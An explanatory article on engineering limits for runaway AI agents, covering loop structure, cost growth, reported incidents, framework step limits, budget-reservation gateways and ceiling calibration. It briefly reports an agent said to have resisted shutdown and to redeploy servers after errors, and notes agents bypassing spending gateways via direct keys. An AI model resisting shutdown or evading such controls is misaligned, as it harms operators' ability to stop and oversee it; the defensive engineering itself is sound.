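# Hard bounds and soft signals for stopping runaway AI agents

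## What a runaway agent is, and the two ways of stopping one

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and giving it tools such as a web search, a database, a command line or a payment service. Companies and private users set agents to fix software, reconcile accounts and gather research, often with nobody watching. A *runaway* is an agent run that keeps consuming resources without making progress on its task, or consumes far more than the task needs. People notice the financial cost first, since model providers charge by the amount of text processed, but a runaway also takes up computing time and the capacity of the services the agent calls.

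Engineers defend against runaway agents with hard bounds and soft signals. Hard bounds, such as a time limit or a budget, end a run at a fixed level regardless of what the agent is doing. Soft signals, such as the same action repeated many times, suggest that a run has gone wrong. Common advice is to use both, with generous limits and early alarms. The value of that advice depends on what each defence misses and what it breaks, which in turn depends on how an agent runs.

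### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to supply all the relevant text each time. This text, called the *context*, includes the instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a web search. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the context, and calls the model again. A *step* is one pass through this loop, consisting of a model call and any resulting tool calls. An *agent run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final answer or a stop.

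The agent loop repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool request, which the software treats as a sign that the task is done. The programmer can't tell in advance how many times it will run, as they could with a loop over a list of 500 invoices. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a project called bisheng. Its code calls a model from the provider Moonshot and repeats the call as long as the reply's status field is empty or contains the value for "tool calls". Each time the model requests a web search, the code appends two more messages to the context and calls the model again, with no maximum number of turns and no timeout. The loop presumably nearly always ends, but only the model's output can end it.

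Most agent frameworks, the libraries on which developers build agents, offer a limit on steps. Hou and colleagues point out that developers may leave the limit out, set it to a useless value or attach it to a part of the program that the loop never passes through. They wrote a scanner that looks for loops without an effective limit and ran it on 6,549 repositories of agent code. It flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is fewer than one repository in a hundred, which is less reassuring than it looks. The scanner covers only loops that are visible in the source code, and the team expressly left out runs that get nowhere for reasons that the code does not reveal. (On the other side, a confirmed case is a loop that could run away. It need not ever have done so.)

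### Seven kinds of runaway

Runaways differ in what repeats, and in some of them nothing repeats at all. The examples in this table are invented for illustration.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result | An agent searches a company wiki for "travel policy", finds nothing, and runs the identical search forty more times |
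| Oscillation | The run swings between two states, each step undoing the one before | A coding agent adds a line to satisfy one test, deletes it to satisfy another, and adds it again |
| Retry storm | A call fails and the failure triggers another attempt, with little or no delay | A payment service is down, and the agent resubmits the payment several times a second |
| Context growth | Each step adds so much text that every later step costs more | An agent copies an entire log file into its context each time it checks a server |
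| Fan-out | One run starts many sub-agents or parallel calls | An agent comparing 300 suppliers starts a sub-agent for each, and each of those starts ten more |
| Varied but unproductive work | Every step is new and none brings the task nearer to its end | A research agent reads ninety articles on a question that the third one answered |
| Hung or overlong call | A single model or tool call does not return, or the model reasons at enormous length | A tool waits for a database lock that no other process will release |

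The kinds overlap. A retry storm is usually a form of repetition, but it has its own row because retries multiply across layers of software. If the agent makes five attempts, and the library it calls makes five attempts for each of those, the failing service receives 25 requests. Context grows in nearly every long run, and this counts as a runaway only when the growth itself is the waste. A limit on steps can't stop a hung call, because the step count doesn't rise while the agent waits. Varied but unproductive work is the hardest kind to recognise, because from the outside it looks like useful work.

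According to Hou and colleagues, endless loops in program code arise from ordinary loops, functions that call themselves, workflows with cycles, retry and repair logic, tools that call the agent again, and agents that delegate to one another. These loops can start without anyone intending harm, although a hostile user or document can also trigger many of them.

### Why cost outruns the number of steps

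Because the software sends the whole context at every step, a long run pays for its early steps over and over. Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first call reads 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000. Step *k* then reads 10,000 + 2,000(*k* − 1) tokens, and a run of *n* steps reads, in total,

10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens.

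For 50 steps this comes to 2.95 million tokens, and for 200 steps to 41.8 million, so four times the steps use 14 times the tokens. At, say, $3 per million input tokens, the short run costs about $9 and the long one about $125. The last 50 of the 200 steps use about 18 million tokens, six times as many as the first 50, so a minute's delay in stopping a runaway costs more the longer the run has been going.

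Two things limit how fast the cost grows. The first is caching, a discount that many providers give on text they have just processed. If re-read text costs a tenth of the normal price, the two runs cost the same as 0.39 million and 4.5 million full-price tokens. Both runs become much cheaper, but the long one still costs nearly 12 times as much as the short one. The second is that every model has a maximum context length. Step 200 in the example reads 408,000 tokens, which is more than some models accept. A run that reaches the limit either fails or continues with a shortened history, typically a summary, after which the cost per step stays roughly level. If the summary omits a failed attempt, the agent can end up repeating it.

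The sums above also leave out the text the model writes, which providers usually charge more for than the text it reads. A model that reasons at length can run up a large bill in very few steps.

### Three reported cases

According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to another program's service) in less than an hour. It generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions, with no attacker involved. That averages more than four calls a second, a little over $3 a call, and more than $800 a minute. The article draws on the September edition of *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy.

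Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he credits to the same report. The agent's job was to reconcile anomalies in a ledger for a global financial-services provider. It hit a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), the tool it called to format the record failed, and it kept attempting corrections. It also had permission to write to the billing databases, which would explain how a loop in one program disrupted live transactions. Churchill thinks the agent lacked a cumulative budget and a cap on the rate of calls, both checked before each paid call. He infers this from the outcome, but the inference is hard to fault, because a cap set anywhere near what a ledger correction needs would have stopped the agent thousands of calls earlier.

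Churchill also dismisses spending alerts, arguing that such a run is over by the time one fires. That is true of alerts that depend on billing data, which can lag by hours, but not of alerts in general. At $800 a minute, an alert ten minutes late would still have saved most of the money, and an alert on repeated tool failures could have come within seconds.

*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a slower case involving smaller sums. Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, came home from two weeks in Europe to find OpenAI charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. A software glitch had erased his chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and he had asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then went through the same data repeatedly on a computer that he could reach only remotely and wasn't checking because his connection was poor.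 He paid just under $500 and got no refund. Codex generated an explanation that it had taken the prompt "too literally", but this is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's account of an earlier run is only more generated text.

The missing safeguard was a limit on automatic top-ups, as Albergotti himself concludes. A prepaid balance of $5 works as a limit because work stops when the credit runs out, but the automatic recharge removed that limit. Each charge was too small to attract attention by itself, and nobody was checking how often the charges came.

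The last case involves DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. An agent tried to scan it for about 24 hours before its operator shut it down, and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* is a first-hand account by the blogger Lan Tian, who dealt with the agent and made fun of it. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, mistakes Lan Tian for the operator, so the article's other details may also be unreliable. According to the article, the agent rented five large servers for a job that a machine costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Most of the bill, however, came from the way the agent handled deployment errors. After each error it deployed the same template again, which created duplicate servers and load balancers. AWS later reduced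 the bill to $1,894.

Cross reports that the agent had neither a cost ceiling nor a human approval step before it spent money. A token limit would have done little, because the money went on rented machines, which run up charges until someone switches them off, whether or not the agent is still running. The agent stopped when its operator shut it down. Cross writes that it resisted shutdown, but the evidence for this is only that other users of the network failed to distract it or wear it out.

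All three stories became public because of the bills, so they don't show how common runaway agents are. None of them mentions a limit that tripped or an alarm that sounded.

### Hard bounds and soft signals

A *hard bound* is a limit on a counted quantity (time, steps, tokens, money, calls) that software outside the model enforces by refusing further work. The value of the limit is the *ceiling*. The enforcement has to be outside the model because an instruction to stop after 20 steps is only more text in the context, which the model may or may not follow.

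A *soft signal* is a measurement of how a run behaves, taken as evidence that it has gone wrong. Examples are the number of identical calls among the last ten and the number of steps since the agent last changed a file. An *alarm* occurs when the measurement crosses a threshold. The March edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends two such measurements: sudden spikes in the ratio of input to output tokens, and illogical sequences of tool use, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. Mandiant recommends these for detecting attacks. Using the ratio to detect runaways would need some care, because in any long run the input grows while the length of each reply may not. A spending alert is also a soft signal, because it tracks money as a budget does but doesn't block further spending.

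The *response* is what the system does when a bound or an alarm trips. The system can warn someone, slow the run down, pause it, hand it over to a person or end it. Pausing or ending a run does less damage if the system has kept a *checkpoint*, a saved state from which an interrupted run can resume.

Each defence can fail in two ways. In an invented example that shows all four failures, the agent from the token calculation has a ceiling of 60 steps and an alarm that trips after five identical calls in a row.

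Suppose the agent gets stuck at step 11 and repeats one call from then on. The alarm trips after step 15. The *detection delay*, meaning the steps or money spent between the start of a runaway and the alarm, is five steps, or 170,000 tokens. With the ceiling alone, the loop would have continued to step 60 and wasted 3.95 million tokens. Suppose instead that the agent rewords its useless query slightly each time. No two calls are identical, so the alarm never trips. This is a *missed runaway*, and only the ceiling ends it. A ceiling can also miss a runaway if the waste stays below it or is in a quantity that nobody counts. For example, a token limit would have missed the servers in the DN42 case.

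The opposite errors affect runs that have nothing wrong with them. A *false stop* ends a run that would have finished its task. For example, a large but legitimate job that needs 75 steps is stopped at step 60, after using 4.1 million tokens and perhaps producing nothing useful. A *false alarm* is triggered by a run that is working normally. An agent waiting for a slow software build, for instance, may properly check the build's status five times in a row and set off the alarm. If the alarm sends a message, somebody has to glance at a screen, but if it ends the run, the false alarm becomes a false stop.

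### Why neither can be exact

No test can correctly predict, for every agent run, whether the run will finish. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. For any program and input, one can build an agent whose only tool executes one instruction of the program per step, and whose model keeps calling the tool until it reports that the program has ended. The agent's run finishes if and only if the program halts. A test that worked for every agent run would therefore work for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

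Strictly, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a test that is right about every case, so many tests can still be right about many cases. For real agents, prediction is hard for more immediate, ordinary reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same task may finish on one run and loop on the next. The outcome also depends on events outside the program, such as whether a broken server comes back. Predicting that a run will finish is also not enough, since a run that would finish after 9,000 steps is still a runaway if the task needed 30, and nobody can say beforehand how many steps an open-ended task needs.

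Both defences therefore replace the unanswerable question with one that can be answered. A hard bound checks whether the run has used more than a set amount. If it covers the whole loop, it guarantees that the agent will stop making new calls, but it cannot distinguish a stuck run from one that was a step away from its answer. A soft signal checks whether the run looks like runs that go wrong. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly in an agent system as anything before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps it from completing effectively. That definition refers to the outcome, but the decision to raise an alarm has to be made before the outcome exists.

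Even exact repetition, the plainest of the seven kinds, does not prove that an agent will loop forever. It would prove this for a program with no outside input and no randomness, which must loop forever once it returns to exactly the same state. But an agent that keeps its full history never returns to the same state, because every step lengthens the context. When the model receives the tenth identical error message, its context also contains the previous nine, and it may respond by trying something else.

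## Choosing what to cap and where to enforce it

A hard bound limits only the quantity it counts. A run can stay within a step limit and still spend thousands of dollars, or stay within a budget and still hold a database lock all night. Anyone who sets a hard bound therefore has to choose what quantity to cap and a place in the system where software can block the next unit of it.

### What each limit leaves free

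| Quantity | What a ceiling guarantees | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Time per call | The agent stops waiting for a model or tool after a known time | The number of calls, and any work that continues after the agent stops waiting |
| Time per run | The agent stops by a known hour | How fast it spends until then |
| Steps | The loop makes a known number of model calls at most | The tokens, tool calls and time that each step uses |
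| Tool calls | The agent makes a known number of requests to its tools | The price of each call, the size of its result, and the model's own reasoning |
| Tokens | Model use stays below a known total | Tool charges, rented machines and waiting time |
| Money | The charges that the software counts stay below a known total | Charges that it doesn't count, and time |
| Recursion depth | Chains of agents that start other agents come to an end | The number of agents at each level |
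| Parallel sub-agents | Only so many work at the same moment | The number that the run starts in total |

Like the step count, tool-call and token counts don't increase during a hung call, so only a time limit can reliably end one. But a time limit is a poor substitute for a budget. The accounting agent that cost $50,000 ran for less than an hour, so a one-hour limit would have saved nothing.

Most frameworks limit steps, which are easy to count but vary greatly in size. According to TanStack's *maxIterations*, the documentation for a step limit in a JavaScript library, one model turn can still produce many parallel tool calls, so developers who need a tool-call budget should add a separate check before each call. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, design guidance for cloud customers, also recommends a separate cap on tool calls. Each call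 incurs charges for both the outside service and the tokens the model reads in the result. Even a cap on tool calls can miss a retry storm if the retries happen inside a tool's library, where one call by the agent may become thousands of requests.

A token limit covers only model usage. A spending limit most directly protects what the owner cares about, but the software can only count charges for which it has a price. If nobody has entered a price for a paid mapping service, calls to that service don't count toward the limit.

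A depth limit does not cap the size of a run. Bubble, a service for building web applications without code, by default lets workflows start other workflows to a depth of 10. One workflow that schedules 1,000 others from a list stays within that limit, because all 1,000 have the same parent and therefore a depth of 1. In the earlier example of the 300 suppliers, the run has 3,300 sub-agents at a depth of two. Allowing only five to work at a time would slow the spending without reducing the total. To limit the total, the software has to count every start or make all the sub-agents share one budget.

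Limits on different quantities can together limit a third, though usually loosely. If a run may take at most 50 steps, and each model call may read at most 200,000 tokens and write at most 10,000, the run can't use more than 10.5 million tokens. But the 50-step run in the earlier token calculation reads only 2.95 million, so a runaway could use more than three times the normal amount before these limits stopped it.

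### What the frameworks do by default

*Running agents*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK (a software kit for building agents), describes a limit on turns, or steps, called `max_turns`. A December 2025 third-party copy of the guide to the JavaScript version, also called *Running agents*, gives the default as 10.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, such as a model call or a tool runner. Despite its name, LangGraph's recursion limit caps the steps a run can take through the graph, and the framework raises an exception when a run exhausts it, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gave the default as 25 in July 2026. Defaults can change between versions, so developers should check their installed version.

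Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK has no default limit, so the loop runs until the Claude model finishes unless the developer sets one. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that open-ended requests can run long, and it calls a budget a good default for agents in production.

| Framework | Default ceiling | What it counts | What happens at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Model turns | An exception, or a final answer that the developer has written in advance |
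| LangGraph | 25 | Supersteps of the graph | An exception, unless the graph checks its remaining steps and returns early |
| Claude Agent SDK | None | Tool-use turns or dollars, if the developer sets a limit | The loop stops |

The numbers in this table are not comparable. Anthropic counts only turns that use a tool, so the final reply doesn't count toward the limit. LangGraph counts *supersteps*, rounds in which the graph runs every node that is due. If an agent has one node for the model and one for the tools, each of its steps takes two supersteps, so a limit of 25 allows 12 steps and a final answer. A developer who copies a limit of 25 from one framework to another may therefore unknowingly double or halve the effective limit.

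Stopping the loop with an exception can also throw away the agent's work. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer called nirgi reported that the caller apparently doesn't get the intermediate state back once the exception occurs. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result, and trying again produced the same exception. These are only two complaints, but in both the user pays for the whole run and gets nothing from it.

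Both frameworks offer a way round this. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return what it has before reaching the limit. OpenAI's kit lets the developer supply an error handler that returns a final answer instead of raising an exception. In OpenAI's example, the answer is a sentence saying that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit. A person would understand that, but a program that checks only whether the run returned an answer would record a success. Anyone who replaces the exception with an answer should also return a status that other software can test.

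### Whether the limit covers the loop

A program can contain a limit and still run forever. Hou and colleagues designed their scanner to catch this problem, and it was right about 68 of the 74 loops it flagged. The scanner traces which pieces of code can lead to which others, including links that exist only through a framework, such as a tool that the developer registers in one file and the model calls from another. It then looks for cycles that can keep making costly calls or adding to the program's context. The scanner counts a limit only if it *covers* the cycle, meaning that it constrains either whatever decides whether the cycle repeats or the part of the program in which the whole cycle runs.

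An agent may have a limit of ten turns while a second program evaluates its answers and sends back the bad ones. The limit covers the agent's loop but not the loop between the agent and the evaluator. Each time the evaluator rejects an answer, the agent starts again with ten new turns.

The `break` in the bisheng loop only exits the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in a single reply, so it can mislead a reader looking for a bound. Only the model's output can end the outer loop, so the scanner doesn't count that exit as a bound.

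Two other confirmed cases look like sensible error handling. LiteRAG's planner asks a model for a plan, discards any parsing error, and asks again until it gets a plan it can parse, with no cap on attempts. When a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty reply, it adds a request for "a real output" to the context and calls the model again. The loop continues as long as the replies are empty, and each call costs a little more. Unbounded retries of this general kind were the most common pattern, with 17 of the 68 cases, followed by unbounded tool calling with 16 and conversations between agents without a turn limit with 14.

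LangGraph's recursion limit doesn't help if a node contains a loop like the one in the NVIDIA assistant, because the whole loop runs within one superstep.

In the six false positives, the loop had a limit that the scanner couldn't connect to it: a counter outside the loop's body, a framework's default of three iterations, or a retry budget combined with timeouts. A human reviewer could miss these limits too, so the surest check is to make the agent loop on purpose and see whether it stops.

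Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also has broader limits. Hou and colleagues' scanner misses runs that make no progress, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on the wording of an answer. It covers only Python projects that use one of eight frameworks. It also uses a language model to filter its 340 initial candidates, and in three repeated runs the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. The team found seven failures that the scanner had missed by reviewing alerts from two comparison methods, so the true number in those repositories is higher than 68 by an unknown amount.

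### When several limits apply

If several time limits cover the same work, the shortest one applies. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in AOS-Bench, a benchmark that hands an agent a stream of computing tasks on one shared machine. For heavy workloads, they limited the agent to 12 hours and each request to the *sandbox*, the isolated environment in which the agent works, to 4 hours. In one set of 15 trials, every run ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds, or almost exactly 4 hours. The 12-hour limit never took effect, apparently because the whole run counted as a single request.

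To see what the agents would do with 10 hours, the team had to raise the request limit. Doubling the agent limit would have changed nothing, because the request limit came first. In their single-task runs, the 90-minute agent limit took effect before the two-hour request limit. A third limit, which wasn't in any configuration file, ended the grading of 54 trials at 10,801 seconds. The team traces it to a default in the surrounding software.

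The memory limit in the same benchmark had a simpler fault. The containers (isolated packages in which the software runs) recorded a limit of 8 GiB, but nothing enforced it. With one of the five systems, memory use exceeded the limit in 40% of the heavy trials. Someone reading only the configuration would have believed that the limit worked, but Zhu and colleagues were also measuring memory use and noticed the overruns. They gave no credit for tasks completed after an overrun.

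Developers can benefit from making inner time limits shorter than outer ones. Suppose a tool call is limited to 2 minutes, a run to 30 minutes and the container to 40 minutes. A hung call then returns an error to the agent, which can try something else. If the run reaches 30 minutes, the agent's software still has 10 minutes to save a checkpoint before the container shuts down. If the limits were reversed, the container would shut down first and any unsaved work would be lost.

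### Retries that reset the count

Each layer of software that retries a failed run can reset the run's limit. Suppose an agent is limited to ten turns per run, a wrapper makes up to five attempts at each job, and the job queue delivers a failed job up to three times. The agent can then take up to 150 turns on one task without any component exceeding its own limit.

The remedy is to attach the count to the task and store it somewhere that persists after the process ends. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a task into fixed subtasks and grants each one a token budget once. The system stores the grant under the subtask's identity, so a retry, a restart, a new plan or a new agent name brings no more tokens. Attempts to recover from a failure draw on a separate pool, which the system fixes at the start and never refills. The system also caps the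 number of attempts in the whole run.

Pauses raise the same problem. When a run pauses for human approval, OpenAI advises developers to resume it from its saved state instead of starting a new turn. That preserves the history, but it preserves the step count only if the saved state includes it. A developer can check by pausing a run at turn eight of a ten-turn limit and counting the turns it takes after resuming.

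### How far spending can pass a cap

A budget that covers the whole loop and never resets can still let spending go over the cap, usually because the cost of a call is available only after the call finishes.

Let the cap be *C* tokens and let *S* be the tokens used by finished calls. The software allows a new call whenever *S* is less than *C*. At most *k* calls are running at any time, and each uses at most *q* tokens. When the software allows the last call, *S* is at most *C* − 1, and up to *k* calls are running, including the new one. Those calls can still add *kq* tokens. The final total is therefore at most

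*C* − 1 + *kq*,

and spending can exceed the cap by just under *kq*. With 20 parallel calls of up to 200,000 tokens each, that is 4 million tokens. A run with a cap of 1 million could use nearly 5 million.

At $3 per million tokens, the excess costs $12, which few companies would notice. But the formula also applies to a budget that many runs share. If 500 such runs draw on one daily budget, up to 10,000 calls can be in progress at once. They could add 2 billion tokens, or $6,000, after the last check that found money left. The excess is unbounded if nothing limits the number of parallel calls.

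Reporting delays make this worse, because the check also misses finished calls that don't yet appear in the total. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, a total ten minutes out of date would have been wrong by more than $8,000.

### Reserving the money first

Spending can't exceed the cap if the software sets aside the full possible cost of each call before making it. Hotels similarly place a hold on a guest's card. Chen and colleagues describe a version for agents, which they tested on normal work and under attack. Every model and tool call must pass through a program called a gateway, which handles each model call in four stages.

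1. **Reserve.** The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds the maximum length of the reply and a small margin for counting errors, and moves that amount from the available balance to a reserved balance. If the balance is too small, it refuses the call. The whole operation is atomic, meaning that two calls can't both claim the same tokens.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to make the call, and then makes it. If the connection drops and nobody can tell whether the call went through, the tokens stay reserved, and the gateway doesn't simply send the call again.
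3. **Settle.** When the provider reports the actual use, the gateway records it as spent and returns the rest of the reservation to the available balance. Failed calls count too, since the provider may charge for them.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects, and only then passes the result to the agent. (What it releases here is the result. The unused tokens have already gone back.)

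The following invented run has a cap of 1 million tokens and has already spent 700,000. Each new call could use up to 80,000.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 700,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Three parallel calls reserve 80,000 each | 700,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| A fourth call asks for 80,000 and has to wait | 700,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| Call 1 settles at 65,000 | 765,000 | 160,000 | 75,000 |
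| Call 2 settles at 70,000 | 835,000 | 80,000 | 85,000 |
| Call 4 reserves 80,000 | 835,000 | 160,000 | 5,000 |

Every row adds up to 1 million. In general, if *H* is the cap, *S* the tokens spent, *P* the tokens reserved and *A* the tokens available, then

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*.

Each operation moves tokens between the three balances and creates none. *A* can't fall below zero, because the gateway refuses any call that *A* can't cover, and *P* can't fall below zero, because no call uses more than its reservation. *S* therefore never exceeds *H*, however many calls run in parallel. Chen and colleagues divide *A* into three accounts, for unallocated tokens, tokens granted to subtasks and tokens for recovery, but the same argument applies.

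The proof assumes that the provider enforces the maximum reply length. If a call uses more tokens than were reserved for it, the gateway stops the run, and Chen and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold for that run. The guarantee also covers only model tokens. A tool call that uses no tokens adds nothing to the ledger, so the gateway separately limits the number of calls, their duration and the size of their results.

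Reserving tokens before each call can make the gateway refuse work that would have fit within the cap. Suppose an agent makes ten calls in a row, each of which uses 30,000 tokens but has to reserve 200,000. The run uses only 300,000 tokens in total, but it needs a cap of at least 470,000, because before the tenth call it has used 270,000 and must reserve another 200,000. With a cap of 400,000, the gateway would refuse the eighth call, although the run had used only 210,000. A lower maximum reply length shrinks the reservations and so reduces the problem, as long as the agent doesn't need long replies.

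### Where to put the check

Developers can enforce a limit in the agent's own loop, at a gateway, or in the account with the provider.

The agent loop is the best place to stop a run cleanly, because the code there has access to the agent's state and can save it or return a partial answer. However, a limit in the loop applies only to calls that pass through it, and the count normally restarts with each new run.

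A gateway can keep one count across many runs and sub-agents. AWS recommends enforcing cost controls outside the agent's loop, so that nobody can persuade the agent to ignore them, and checking the budget before each call instead of sending an alert afterwards. It suggests using three budgets at once: per cycle, to end a single runaway loop; per task, to limit all the work on one request; and per day, to limit sustained overuse. AWS sells the products it recommends for this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. An agent with a command line and a key in a configuration file could bypass the gateway and call the service directly. In Chen and colleagues' design, the operator holds all the passwords and keys for the models and tools, so a call that bypasses the gateway fails.

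Only the provider's account records every charge, including charges from calls that bypassed the gateway. Microsoft describes an Azure set-up in which a script switches off access to the OpenAI models when spending reaches a threshold, and a person has to switch it back on. This works even if the agent's own software is broken. But it is as slow as the billing data it depends on, and it stops every agent that uses the account, including the healthy ones, so it makes sense as a last resort behind a gateway.

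### Stopping what the agent started

When software ends an agent, programs that the agent started may continue. For example, if a coding agent starts a test server in the background and the operating system then ends only the agent's process, the server normally keeps running. Similarly, an agent that times out while waiting for a slow database query doesn't necessarily cancel the query.

Running the agent and everything it starts in one container solves most of this on a single machine, because stopping the container ends all the processes in it. Zhu and colleagues gave the containers for their heavy workloads a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, twice the limit on the agent. Such a limit works even if the software meant to stop the agent has crashed.

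A container limit doesn't reach work on other machines, such as rented servers or jobs on a computing cluster. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, points out that existing controls on agents that use supercomputers check a job only when the agent submits it. In his own system, which his company develops, a supervisor runs alongside every process of the job and pauses the process unless its short-term permission to continue keeps being renewed. Metere designed this for hijacked agents, but it would also work for runaways, because their work stops when nobody renews the permission. Setting an expiry date on rented servers is a simpler way to get the same kind of protection.

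To shut down an agent, the software should first refuse new calls, then cancel those in progress, and only then end processes and delete rented machines. The DN42 agent responded to deployment errors by deploying again, so it might well have replaced its servers if its operator had deleted them while it was still running.

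## Deciding how high a ceiling should be

When a hard bound covers the whole loop, a low ceiling stops runaways early but also stops good runs that happen to be long. Raising the ceiling spares more of the good runs but lets each runaway use more resources. The right level depends on how long successful runs take and on how bad it is to stop a good run compared with letting a runaway continue.

A ceiling has to be based on the recorded lengths of real runs, measured in the unit the hard bound counts. The average length is a poor guide because a ceiling affects only the longest runs. Two agents with the same average can need very different ceilings if one occasionally gets a job ten times the usual size.

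### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent's successful runs have a median length of 12 steps. Their lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a spread of 1, meaning the natural logarithm of the length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the runs take between 4 and 33 steps, and a few take more than 100.

The avoidable cost per run, averaged over all runs, is

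cost(*c*) = *p* · *k* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *V* · (1 − *F*(*c*)),

where

- *c* is the ceiling, in steps;
- *p* is the share of runs that turn into runaways, here 1%;
- *k* is the price of a step, here $0.50;
- *V* is the loss from one false stop, here $40, for a result that doesn't arrive and the time of the person who has to sort it out;
- *F*(*c*) is the share of good runs that finish within *c* steps.

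The term *p* · *k* · *c* is the money lost to runaways, which all run until they reach the ceiling. The rest of the formula is the loss from false stops. For the log-normal distribution, *F*(*c*) = Φ(ln(*c*/12)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. With a ceiling of 50 steps, ln(50/12) is 1.43. Since 7.7% of a bell curve lies more than 1.43 standard deviations above its centre, the ceiling stops 7.7% of the good runs.

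| Ceiling (steps) | Good runs stopped | Lost to runaways, per run | Lost to false stops, per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% | $0.13 | $9.17 | $9.29 |
| 50 | 7.7% | $0.25 | $3.04 | $3.29 |
| 100 | 1.7% | $0.50 | $0.67 | $1.17 |
| 145 | 0.64% | $0.73 | $0.25 | $0.98 |
| 200 | 0.25% | $1.00 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| 500 | 0.01% | $2.50 | $0.00 | $2.50 |

The best ceiling is about 145 steps, 12 times the median. At that point, raising the ceiling by one step adds half a cent to the expected cost of runaways and saves half a cent in false stops. A developer who simply doubled the median for safety would pay more than nine times as much.

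The ceiling doesn't have to be exact, because any value from 115 to 185 steps costs within 7 cents of the best one. Half the best ceiling costs $1.81 per run and double costs $1.48, so with these figures, someone who is unsure should err on the high side.

### What moves the answer

Few owners know *p* or *V* precisely, so it helps to see how much the best ceiling shifts when only one input changes.

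| Change to the example | Best ceiling (steps) |
|---|---|
| None | 145 |
| A false stop costs $4 | 69 |
| A false stop costs $400 | 265 |
| 10% of runs are runaways | 66 |
| Spread of 0.5 | 56 |
| Spread of 1.5 | 259 |

A tenfold error in the cost of a false stop changes the ceiling by a factor of about two, and an error of 0.5 in the spread changes it by about as much. Rough guesses about money are therefore good enough, but the lengths of the longer runs are worth measuring carefully.

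The formula assumes that every step costs $0.50. If the cost instead grows with the context, as in the earlier token calculation, the best ceiling falls only to about 126 steps. The formula also holds *V* fixed, but a good run that is still going at step 145 has already spent $72.50. If the owner has to restart the job from nothing, that money is part of the loss, and the best ceiling rises to about 187. A much lower ceiling makes sense if there is a checkpoint where someone can look at the stopped run and let it continue, because a false stop then takes only a few minutes of attention.

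The formula also leaves out runs that fail without running away. Stopping one of these early saves money and loses nothing, which is a reason to set the ceiling somewhat lower. The formula assumes that only the ceiling ends a runaway, but an alarm that caught some runaways sooner would make a high ceiling cheaper. It also counts only costs that someone can express in dollars per step or per stop, which excludes a database lock held all night or a robot halted halfway through a movement.

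Finally, the formula gives an average. An owner with thousands of unrelated runs can rely on an average, but runaways often have a common cause. If a broken service sends 100 runs into a loop on the same night, a ceiling of 145 steps lets them spend a total of $7,250. A per-run ceiling can't prevent that, so the daily budget has to be set separately.

### Calibrating on normal runs

An owner who can't put a price on a false stop can choose an acceptable rate of false stops instead. Call this rate *α*. The owner collects the lengths of *n* normal runs, sorts them from shortest to longest, and sets the ceiling at the length with rank

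⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 runs and *α* = 5%, the formula gives 95.95, so the ceiling is the 96th length in the list.

The rule uses *n* + 1 because the ceiling has to work for the next run, which isn't in the list. If the next run is no different in kind from the *n* old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 places when all the runs are sorted by length. With 19 old runs, the rule picks the longest, and the chance that the new run is longer is 1 in 20, or exactly 5%. With 18, the ceiling would have to be the 19th length, which doesn't exist. A rate of 5% therefore needs at least 19 old runs, and a rate of 1% needs at least 99. This holds for any shape of distribution, so there is no need to assume that the lengths are log-normal.

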